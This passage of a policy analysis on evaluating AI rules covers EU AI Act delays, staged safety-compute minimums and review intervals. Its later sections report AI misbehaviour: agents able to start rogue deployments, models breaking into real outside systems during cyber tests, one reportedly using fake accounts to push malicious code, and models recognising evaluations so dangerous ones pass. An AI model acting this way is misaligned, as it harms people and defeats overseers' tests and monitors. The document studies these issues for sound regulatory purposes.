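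Under the original timetable, the officials writing the 2028 report would have had two years of experience with the high-risk duties for listed uses. They will now have eight months, and the duties for products will start on the day the report is due. Legislators who postpone a duty should therefore check whether the reviews that depend on it need to move too.

### Did the EU learn or give in?

Supporters of the postponement can describe it as learning from evidence. The Commission received 718 responses to its consultations in spring 2025 and 513 to another that autumn, and found that compliance costs could rise because standards and authorities were missing. The amendment also tightened some rules. Its ban on "nudification" apps came from a part of the Act that officials had to keep under review. Legislators gave companies with AI generators already on the market four extra months to start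 marking AI-made content, rather than the six the Commission had proposed.

Critics think the EU yielded to pressure. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) compares the Commission's proposals with technology companies' demands. The Good Lobby's *What if the Digital Omnibus was written by the industry?* (2026) reports that seven of the eight changes in that analysis closely match the companies' positions. Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. CCIA Europe, an association that includes all of these companies except Microsoft according to Niestadt's list, asked for the fixed dates that became law.

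A law can match a lobbyist's wishes without lobbying being the cause. Those eight changes also concern several digital laws, not just the AI Act. The standards were late, and small-business associations wanted them in place before the duties began. But the delay can't explain why the same amendment weakened the duty to train staff in AI, since that duty didn't depend on the standards. Lobbying and the late standards probably each explain part of the amendment.

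The Commission did not carry out an impact assessment, which made its proposal harder to judge. It argued that there were "no policy options that could meaningfully be tested and compared", yet within months legislators were choosing between a trigger and fixed dates. Niestadt reports an estimate that the new timetable would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission did not expect its proposal to change the Act's effect on fundamental rights, although people would go without some protections for up to 16 more months.

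A clause in the original Act could have prevented much of this dispute. Under such a clause, if standards weren't available by August 2025, the high-risk duties would have started 12 months after the standards became available, or on a fixed date if that came first. The delay would have been automatic, and nobody could have used it to reopen other parts of the law. Instead, legislators needed eight months to pass the amendment, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to start.

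### Starting a safety-compute minimum at 5%

The AI Futures Project proposes a way to introduce in stages its minimum share of computing power for published safety research. The minimum would start at about 5%, low enough that little would be lost if companies in effect used it all to make AI more capable. Companies would have to publish all results and code, except for parts exempted in advance, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask outside auditors for further exemptions. Officials would adjust these terms until the research seemed to improve safety without improving capabilities too much, then raise the minimum to about 25%.

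This is a good use of staging, because nobody knows how well the publication rule will work and a mistake at 5% is cheap. But "seems to improve safety" is too vague for a trigger. With invented values, a more precise version might look like this:

| Element | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicators | Share of projects that independent reviewers judge useful for safety, and the estimated benefit to capabilities |
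| Values | At least 60% useful, and a benefit to capabilities worth at most a fifth of the computing power used |
| Data source | 100 published projects, which auditors pick at random |
| Who decides | A named federal agency |
| How fast | Within 30 days of the auditors' report |
| If nobody acts | The minimum rises to 25% after a year |

A random sample of 100 projects has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, so a result of 55% wouldn't show that the research had missed the 60% target.

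The benefit to capabilities is harder to judge because it can look harmless in the first stage. The AI Futures Project in effect assumed in its modelling that the benefit would equal a fifth of the computing power used. At that ratio, the benefit would be only one percentage point at the 5% stage, which officials could easily overlook, but five points at 25%. Officials should therefore estimate the ratio from individual projects instead of waiting for an effect on the company's overall progress.

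If the minimum rises only after good results, a company that wants to keep it at 5% has a reason to do poor safety research. If it rises by default, poor research delays the increase only if the agency decides it should. Intermediate steps at 10% and 15% would also show whether research quality falls as companies run out of good projects or qualified researchers.

### If-then rules for automated AI research

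An if-then rule requires nothing until a specified condition is met. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, recommends this approach for AI research that AI systems carry out themselves. Officials would specify which research activities could cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. If a company exceeded a threshold, the government would encourage it to move staff and computing power to safety research, protection against AI misuse, or wider use of existing AI.

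The Institute for Progress wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, to write the guidelines in advance. They would set out which levels of risk are unacceptable, what human oversight automated research needs, and how to move resources without ruining AI companies. The institute doesn't think current automation justifies moving resources this way, and if a threshold were exceeded, officials would only consider doing so. They could use their judgement, but nothing would happen unless they decided to act.

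People who disagree about the future can support the same if-then rule. Someone who expects AI research to speed up sharply gets a plan for that case, while a sceptic can accept the plan because they think the condition will probably never be met. They still have to agree on how to measure whether it has been met. The Institute for Progress notes that Anthropic's benchmarks suggested its recent models had started a faster trend, whereas Epoch AI's independent benchmarks showed no recent speed-up as of August 2026. A rule triggered by faster progress might therefore have taken effect under one set of benchmarks but not the other. Drafters have to name the data source, and preferably decide what happens if another source contradicts it.

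### How often to review a rule

If a measure of AI capability doubles every *T* months, it grows by a factor of 2<sup>*m*/*T*</sup> in *m* months. With a doubling time of four months, it grows eightfold between yearly reviews (2<sup>12/4</sup>) and about 1.7-fold between quarterly ones (2<sup>3/4</sup>). The Institute for Progress gives a longer doubling time, roughly seven months, for the length of software tasks that AI can complete.

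| Time between reviews | Growth if the measure doubles every 4 months | Growth if it doubles every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 1.3-fold |
| 6 months | 2.8-fold | 1.8-fold |
| 12 months | 8-fold | 3.3-fold |
| 4 years | 4,096-fold | 116-fold |

Growth may not stay constant for four years, but even at the slower rate, the AI Act's general review is too infrequent for anything that depends on what the best models can do. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (Xavier, 2026) recommends quarterly or half-yearly reviews for public institutions, though nobody has tested the framework that includes this advice.

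Frequent reviews don't help much if the decision that follows is slow. A capability could pass a threshold just after a review, so a regulator has to allow for the full interval between reviews plus the time needed to act. The amendment to the AI Act took eight months from proposal to law. If legislation takes that long and reviews are quarterly, the delay can reach 11 months, in which time a capability metric that doubles every four months grows 6.7-fold. If an agency could change the rule within a month, the delay would be at most four months and the metric would only double.

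The less often a regulator reviews a measure, the earlier the measure's trigger has to act. Suppose the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every four months, and a regulator wants a restriction in place before AI can complete tasks that take a skilled person 32 hours. If the regulator reviews the measure quarterly and needs a month to act, it can set the trigger at 16 hours. If it reviews the measure yearly, it has to set the trigger at about 3.4 hours, when many people would see no reason for a restriction.

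### False alarms, missed alarms and unstable rules

A trigger that acts early will often act unnecessarily. Suppose 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 10% of the safe ones. On average, it flags 14 of every 100 models, and about two-thirds of those are safe, so a company could reasonably complain about false alarms.

But the two kinds of mistake may not be equally harmful. If releasing a dangerous model does 50 times as much harm as holding back a safe one, the regulator should hold back any model with more than a 1 in 51 chance of being dangerous, or about 2%. A flagged model has a 32% chance and an unflagged one about 0.6%, so the regulator should follow the test even though most of the models it flags are safe. A flagged model that then passed a second, independent test with the same accuracy would still have a 5% chance of being dangerous,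 which is above the 2% threshold.

Repeated false alarms can still make a rule hard to defend. One remedy is to start with a minor burden, such as two weeks of closer testing, and keep longer restrictions for models that still look dangerous afterwards. This requires fairly reliable tests, which regulators may not have if models can recognise that they are being tested.

Frequent changes also impose costs on companies. A developer may order chips and plan data centres years ahead, so a cap that moved every quarter could leave it with equipment it couldn't use as intended. Postponements penalise companies that prepare early. For example, if a company would spend €100,000 preparing on time, waiting might cost it €40,000 more if the deadline holds and it has to rush, but €60,000 less if the deadline is postponed. Waiting is then cheaper on average when the chance of a postponement is above 40%.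 If the EU's delay leads companies to expect another one, fewer will be ready in December 2027, which would become an argument for delaying again.

Drafters can limit the instability by giving companies notice of ordinary changes, restricting each change to, say, five percentage points, and using separate thresholds for tightening and loosening. If a cap tightens when an index gains more than 10 points in six months and loosens when it gains fewer than 10, small measurement errors could switch the rule back and forth. Loosening the cap only when the gain is below 7 points avoids most of this. Emergency triggers need a separate, faster procedure, because six months' notice would defeat their purpose.

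### Acting before the evidence is complete

The Collingridge dilemma closely resembles what Xavier, following the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, calls the "evidence dilemma", in which acting early may lock in a poor rule but waiting may expose people to harm.

Learning by doing works when a government can correct its mistakes. If a rule on hiring software is too weak at first, employers will unfairly reject some applicants, but officials can find out and tighten it. The AI Futures Project points out that judging results afterwards doesn't work when a single failure is irreversible and unacceptable. For that kind of harm, the rules should start strict and loosen only when there is evidence that the last relaxation was safe. The group suggests a temporary pause as a possible first step, to be replaced by rules that allow training to resume. Its minimum for safety compute can start low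 because a failure at that stage only wastes some computing power.

The group warns that waiting for a clear milestone is also risky because, by the time everyone agrees that AI has reached it, AI may already have passed more dangerous ones, or the government may have changed its mind about acting. An early, mild rule gives officials and auditors practice and makes a stricter one easier to introduce later. The group's members disagree about whether to slow AI development aggressively now, but they all support trying out a moderate version. The Institute for Progress adds that an unprepared government might respond to a crisis with a crude measure, such as a ban on new data centres.

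There are also strong arguments against acting early. A short pause may add time when researchers know least about the danger. If companies then catch up quickly, as felipecalerof expects, the pause may add no time later, when it would be most useful. The Institute for Progress emphasises that a slowdown can also delay medical treatments and economic growth. Finally, felipecalerof reports the argument that governments should not create the power to slow AI down until they need it, because they may use it when another tool would be better.

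Most of these objections apply to restrictions, not preparation. Legislators could require audited reports on computing power and internal models now, which would give them a baseline and show whether the indicators work. They could also pass a cap that stays inactive until a trigger is met and expires after three years unless they renew it. This wouldn't fully resolve the worry about misused power, because a government could pressure whoever measures the indicator. But it would have to do so while auditors were watching and before a known deadline.

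## How uncertainty about AI systems limits the assessment

A cap that stays inactive until a trigger is met is useful only if someone can tell when the trigger has been met. Evaluators of AI rules need facts about AI systems that outsiders, and sometimes developers, don't have. They may not know which models companies have, what staff use them for, or how companies divide their computing power. They may not know what a model can do, because tests can miss abilities or overstate them. They also may not know how it will behave, because a model that acts well in a test may act differently in use.

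| What evaluators don't know | Part of the assessment it weakens | A mistake that can follow |
|---|---|---|
| State | Baseline | Assuming that nobody uses a new model before its release |
| Capability | Scope and triggers | Setting a threshold that the best models have already passed |
| Behaviour | Estimated effect | Counting on a test to stop models that pass it and later do harm |

### Models that outsiders can't see

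Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models as of 15 July. The most capable was an internal model, Model 2, which was slightly more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, a model that outsiders had already tested. An evaluator who relied on public announcements would have slightly underestimated how capable the company's best model was and would not have known that staff had Model 2.

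Models used inside a company matter more as risks arise earlier in development. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks now emerge during development. If a company lets its staff use a model from February and releases it in June, a rule that requires tests before release does nothing about the four months of internal use. If four in ten frontier models never leave the company, the rule misses those too, and an evaluator who counts only released models won't notice the gap.

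For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and described how they used and monitored AI. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, but could not make them highly robust. It expected their robustness to increase substantially within months. A legislator could not have made this baseline assessment from public sources.

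The arrangement was voluntary, though. Any company could have left without anyone announcing it, and each could redact its own information. METR also admits that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. All four companies stayed, but in a later round those with the worst findings might leave, which would make the published results look better than the industry really was.

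Even close access doesn't let outsiders check a baseline. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine it. Evaluators can still use the estimate, but they should take the whole range of 1.3 to 3 times instead of the central figure.

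Developers can be wrong about their own operations too. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence that its models were not automating research. METR (2026) objected that the sample was small, the questions were coarse and Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR agreed with the report's conclusion that the risk was very low, but only because of later evidence. It would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

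Anthropic also had trouble counting its own incidents. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts and found three cases in which its models had broken into real outside systems. In August, staff found a fourth case, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. An evaluator who used the July count of three as a baseline would have been a quarter too low, even though the company had disclosed everything it knew.

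### What capability tests miss and overstate

In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that every public model METR had tested had failed, but it sometimes misread detailed instructions. The tasks were not hard enough to establish an upper limit on what it could do. METR judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, based on evidence that included past trends and some information from Anthropic. If a law applied only to models with that ability, the test would not have settled whether the law covered Mythos 5.

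Tests can also overstate a model's capability. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* points out that 64 of the tasks in HCAST (about 34%), a collection that METR uses to measure task length, have public solutions that models have almost certainly seen in training. It is unclear how many of those tasks are among the 97 in the benchmark itself. If a third of the benchmark's tasks had public solutions, and a model solved 90% of those but only 50% of the others, its overall score would be about 63%. A trigger set at 60% would take effect, although the model solves only half of the tasks that are new to it. A trigger based on growth would be less affected, as long as public solutions inflated the scores of successive models equally.

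Two well-informed assessors can disagree about whether a model has reached a threshold. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR had extensive non-public data, and a regulator with less access would find it harder to decide. Anthropic had also updated its threshold for automated research since its previous risk report. The requirements of a law that simply referred to "the developer's own threshold" could therefore change without legislators acting.

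Sometimes no test results are available. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations after an incident in its cybersecurity testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that it could resume most of its evaluation work only around the start of October, about two months after it published its account of the incident. If a release rule had depended on those tests, the regulator would have had to either hold back every new model during the pause or let them all through.

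### The record of forecasts about pace

Legislators set thresholds and starting dates according to how fast they expect AI to improve. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, who have the best record of predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

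Todd's forecasts also underestimated the speed of progress. In March 2025 Todd projected a score of 32% on FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94% by September. A drafter who relied on this projection might have set a trigger at 50% and expected a regulator to have until at least 2027 to prepare. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the figure was $100 billion in July. An assessment that used this forecast would also have underestimated the cost of a rule that delays a model, because developers would lose more sales than expected.

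These errors don't justify assuming that progress will always be faster than forecast. The forecasts cover the same 18 months, so one surprise could have made most of them wrong. Forecasters who expected very fast progress overestimated it. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that the measures for which they had made numerical predictions were advancing at about 65% of the predicted pace. By July, a preliminary update put this at 75%. The AI Futures Model has since needed a large correction towards faster progress.

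An evaluator can allow for errors in both directions. In this example, a law takes effect in 12 months and forecasters expect a dangerous milestone in 24.

| Actual pace compared with the forecast | Milestone arrives after | Time the law has to work first |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 37 months | 25 months |
| 100% | 24 months | 12 months |
| 150% | 16 months | 4 months |
| 200% | 12 months | None |

If legislators can start the law six months earlier, they gain six months of protection in every row, including the last, where the law would otherwise provide none.

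### Whether good conduct in a test predicts good conduct in use

Anthropic's August report concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers didn't intend, was low as of July. METR's best guess, given in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. METR gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the report's methods would detect a higher risk.

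METR's reason for agreeing affects how long an evaluator can rely on the finding. If risk is low because models behave well, it may stay low as they improve, but if they simply lack the ability to do serious harm, the finding will stop holding as they gain it. METR's agreement is therefore good evidence for a baseline in July 2026 but poor evidence for one in 2028. It also provides little support for a law that would make other companies copy Anthropic's safeguards. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, the reviewers thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report, so wider access might have changed their view in either direction.

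One reason to distrust good results is evaluation awareness, a model's belief, right or wrong, that it is being tested. This was already METR's main concern when it reviewed Anthropic's assessment of whether Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage the company's work (METR, 2026). AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

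The 96% of results in which the model suspected a test may still be informative, because a model can consider the possibility and reject it, or suspect a test and behave as it would anyway. An evaluator would also need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use. If the rate is also 96% there, suspicion can't explain much of any difference in behaviour between the two settings. If it is 10%, good behaviour in the test may reveal little about behaviour with customers.

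The four incidents that Anthropic disclosed involved the opposite confusion. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. Anthropic judged this behaviour misaligned but found no attempt at concealment.

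An evaluator who treated these incidents as typical of ordinary use would probably overestimate the danger, because the models had been misinformed and ran without the safeguards of released products. Ignoring the incidents would also be a mistake, since real users sometimes give models false or incomplete information. The incidents also show that testing itself can cause accidents, a risk that an assessment of mandatory testing could easily leave out. If a law doubles the number of hazardous tests, it doubles the opportunities for such accidents unless testers improve their security at the same time.

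The rate of incidents depends heavily on which tests are counted. Anthropic's first search found three incidents in about 141,000 transcripts, or one in 47,000. For the AISI incident, which involved Mythos 5, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 runs, or about one in five. These rates differ by a factor of roughly 10,000. The two groups defined incidents differently, and AISI had deliberately given the model internet access. Neither rate should be used to calculate how much harm a rule would prevent among ordinary users.

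Newer models behaved better in this kind of test, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from the models' awareness of being evaluated. The answer could change an estimate of a rule's benefit by a factor of several. If bad conduct in tests falls from 20% of runs to 5% because of training, a rule that halves bad conduct in use will prevent it in 2.5% of tasks. If it falls only because the models recognize the tests, and the rate in use is still 20%, the same rule will prevent it in 10% of tasks.

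Watching models in use could help settle such questions, but this is also getting harder. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's bad actions are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Assessors of a monitoring rule should therefore not assume that monitors will catch as much in the rule's third year as in its first.

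### How missed models change the value of a release rule

Evaluators can calculate how evaluation awareness affects a rule that holds back any model that fails a safety test. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 new models, 100 are dangerous. The test catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the safe models.

- Of the 100 dangerous models, the test flags 80 and passes 20.
- Of the 900 safe models, it flags 45 and passes 855.

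A model that passes the test has a 20 / (20 + 855), or 2.3%, chance of being dangerous. Without the test, the chance would be 10%, so the rule looks effective.

Now suppose half of the dangerous models behave well because they detect the test. All 50 of those pass. The test catches 80% of the other 50, so ten more pass, which makes 60. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous rises to 60 / (60 + 855), or 6.6%. The rule's benefit halves, because it stops 40 dangerous models instead of 80, but it still holds back 45 safe models.

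| Share of dangerous models that pass by recognising the test | Dangerous models stopped | Chance that a model that passes is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80 | 2.3% |
| 25% | 60 | 4.5% |
| 50% | 40 | 6.6% |
| 75% | 20 | 8.6% |
| 100% | 0 | 10.5% |

In the last row, a model that passes the test is slightly more likely to be dangerous than an untested one, because only safe models fail.

The benefit halves only if all dangerous models would do equal harm. If the 50 that recognise the test are more capable and would each do three times as much harm as the others, the benefit falls by three-quarters.

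A second test is much less useful when dangerous models recognise both tests. If no dangerous models recognise either test, and the tests make independent mistakes, adding a second test with the same accuracy cuts the chance that a model that passes is dangerous from 2.3% to 0.5%. If half of the dangerous models recognise both tests, adding the second only cuts that chance from 6.6% to 6.0%. Legislators who respond to doubts about a test by requiring more tests of the same kind may therefore gain very little.

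Nobody knows which row of the table describes real models. AISI's 96% figure measures how often one model considered the possibility that it was being tested. Choosing a row would require knowing how many dangerous models passed because they considered that possibility.

### Ranges and worst cases

The simplest remedy is to publish a range instead of a single figure. An evaluator might think that a release rule will cover 60% to 90% of frontier models, that 50% to 100% of dangerous models won't recognise the rule's test, and that the test will catch 60% to 80% of those. If these shares are independent, the rule stops between 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 18% and 0.9 × 1 × 0.8 = 72% of dangerous models.

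That fourfold range accurately reflects the uncertainty but may be too wide to help a legislator. It becomes more useful if the evaluator works out how much each unknown contributes to it. Fixing coverage at 75% would narrow the range to 2.7-fold, and fixing the test's accuracy at 70% would narrow it to threefold. Assuming that 75% of models don't recognise the test would narrow it to twofold, so that share is the most valuable unknown to resolve here, though probably also the hardest.

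Ranges can also mislead. The forecasting record suggests that experts' ranges for AI are often too narrow, and evaluators won't include possibilities they have never considered. Anthropic warns in its list of limitations that models may have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes. It also warns that capabilities or tendencies may change suddenly with scale, which a range based on last year's models would not cover.

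An evaluator who uses a worst-case bound does not have to choose a probability. They make the least favourable credible assumption and check whether the measure is still worth having. For a rule that depends on a test, the worst case is the last row of the table, where the rule stops no dangerous models and still delays 45 safe ones. No such rule can pass this check, so requiring every measure to pass would be unreasonable. The check is more useful for comparing measures whose worst cases differ.

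It's also hard to say how bad the worst case is. *Rare Events May Dominate Misalignment Risk* (Scheurer, Hobbhahn and Meinke, 2026) analysed the estimated cost of AI agents' mistakes in 25,400 coding sessions. The costliest 1% of sessions accounted for 20% of the total cost. Two statistical distributions fitted the data best. With 10,000 times as many sessions, the costliest would typically cost about $10,000 under one distribution and $760,000 under the other, and an evaluator could defend either figure with the same data.

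Rare, costly failures also make the frequency of bad behaviour a poor measure of a rule's benefit. If 99 mistakes cost $1,000 each and another costs $1 million, a rule that prevents half of the small ones almost halves the number of mistakes but reduces the total cost by only 4.5%.

### Rules that depend less on test results

Legislators can choose measures that don't depend on test results. A waiting period for every model above a compute threshold, a cap on research compute, and a duty to protect model weights from theft can all apply without anyone deciding which models are dangerous. Enforcing these rules still requires measuring something, such as a date or a quantity of computing power, but a model's behaviour during a test doesn't affect that measurement.

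Such rules also burden safe models. In the example of 1,000 models, a rule that held back all of them would stop the 100 dangerous ones but also delay the 900 safe ones. If no model recognises the test, this rule stops 20 more dangerous models than the release rule and delays 855 more safe ones, or about 43 safe models for each extra dangerous one. If half of the dangerous models recognise the test, it stops 60 more dangerous models than the release rule, and the ratio falls to about 14 safe models for each. A legislator who thought stopping one dangerous model was worth delaying up to 20 safe ones would prefer the release rule in the first case and holding back every model in the second.

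Delaying a model's release prevents harm only if the model becomes harmless in the meantime, for instance because developers find and correct the fault. If they can't find it, the delay only postpones the harm. General rules also depend on knowledge of the industry, since a regulator can't apply a waiting period to a model it doesn't know exists.

### Paying for visibility first

Sometimes the best decision is to spend money on finding out more before choosing a rule. Evaluators can calculate the value of information, which is how much they expect it to improve a decision.

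A hypothetical release rule would cost $30 million over its lifetime. It would prevent $80 million of harm if dangerous behaviour is common and $5 million if it is rare. Legislators think there is a 30% chance that it is common. The expected benefit is 0.3 × 80 + 0.7 × 5 = $27.5 million, which is less than the cost, so they would reject the rule.

If they could learn the truth from an audit, they would adopt the rule only in the case where its benefits exceed its costs by $50 million. There is a 30% chance of that, so perfect information is worth 0.3 × $50 million = $15 million. They should never pay more than this for evidence on the question.

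Real audits make mistakes. If an audit is right 80% of the time in either case, there is a 24% chance that it correctly reports common danger and a 14% chance that it does so wrongly. Adopting the rule after a wrong report loses $25 million. The audit is therefore worth

0.24 × 50 − 0.14 × 25 = $8.5 million.

An audit with 60% accuracy would be worth only $2 million. Legislators should pay $4 million for the more accurate audit but not for this one. They should also account for the delay. If the rule would last five years and the audit takes one of them, the more accurate audit's value falls by about a fifth, to $6.8 million.

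Information has no value for a decision it can't change. If the rule cost $4 million instead of $30 million, it would be worth adopting whether danger was common or rare, so paying for an audit first would only delay it.

Facts about the state of the industry are usually the easiest to obtain, because companies already have them in their records. Audited reports on how companies divide their computing power would improve the baseline for nearly every measure discussed here. Better information on capability requires harder tests, which take time to build. Researchers may have no reliable method for assessing behaviour. Cotra, who has worked on METR's investigations, argues that companies' safety claims are mostly too vague to verify, so outside investigators should first produce much more evidence and publish as much of it as possible. Publication lets other scientists judge the investigators'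 conclusions and helps competing companies learn from each other, since they can't easily share information in private.

Cotra's proposal would also create more work for organisations like METR, but the case for it doesn't depend on trusting them, since published evidence lets others find their mistakes. Six METR staff now have employee-like access to Anthropic, which cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis (春夏冬, 2026, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*). But METR's November assessment shows that a company can give investigators access and still keep the most informative evidence from everyone else. A government that pays for an investigation should settle in advance what legislators will be allowed to see.

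### Estimates that survive these unknowns

Some effects of an AI rule can still be usefully estimated in advance because they barely depend on how AI systems behave. If five companies each need 20 people at $300,000 a year to prepare and check reports, a disclosure duty costs $30 million a year whether 1% or 10% of their models are dangerous. Evaluators can get the hours and wages wrong, but companies can correct those figures after the first few reports. Other costs are less certain, because the cost of a release rule depends on how many safe models fail the test, and the cost of a research compute cap depends on how much computing power companies now use for research.

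Disclosure duties can also be justified without knowing how dangerous AI is, because their purpose is to help find out. In the audit example, company records that raised an audit's accuracy from 60% to 80% would be worth $6.5 million to that one decision, before counting any other use. The disclosures still have to be accurate, and somebody has to be able to act on them. If legislators would reject the release rule whatever the reports contained, the records would be worth nothing to that decision.
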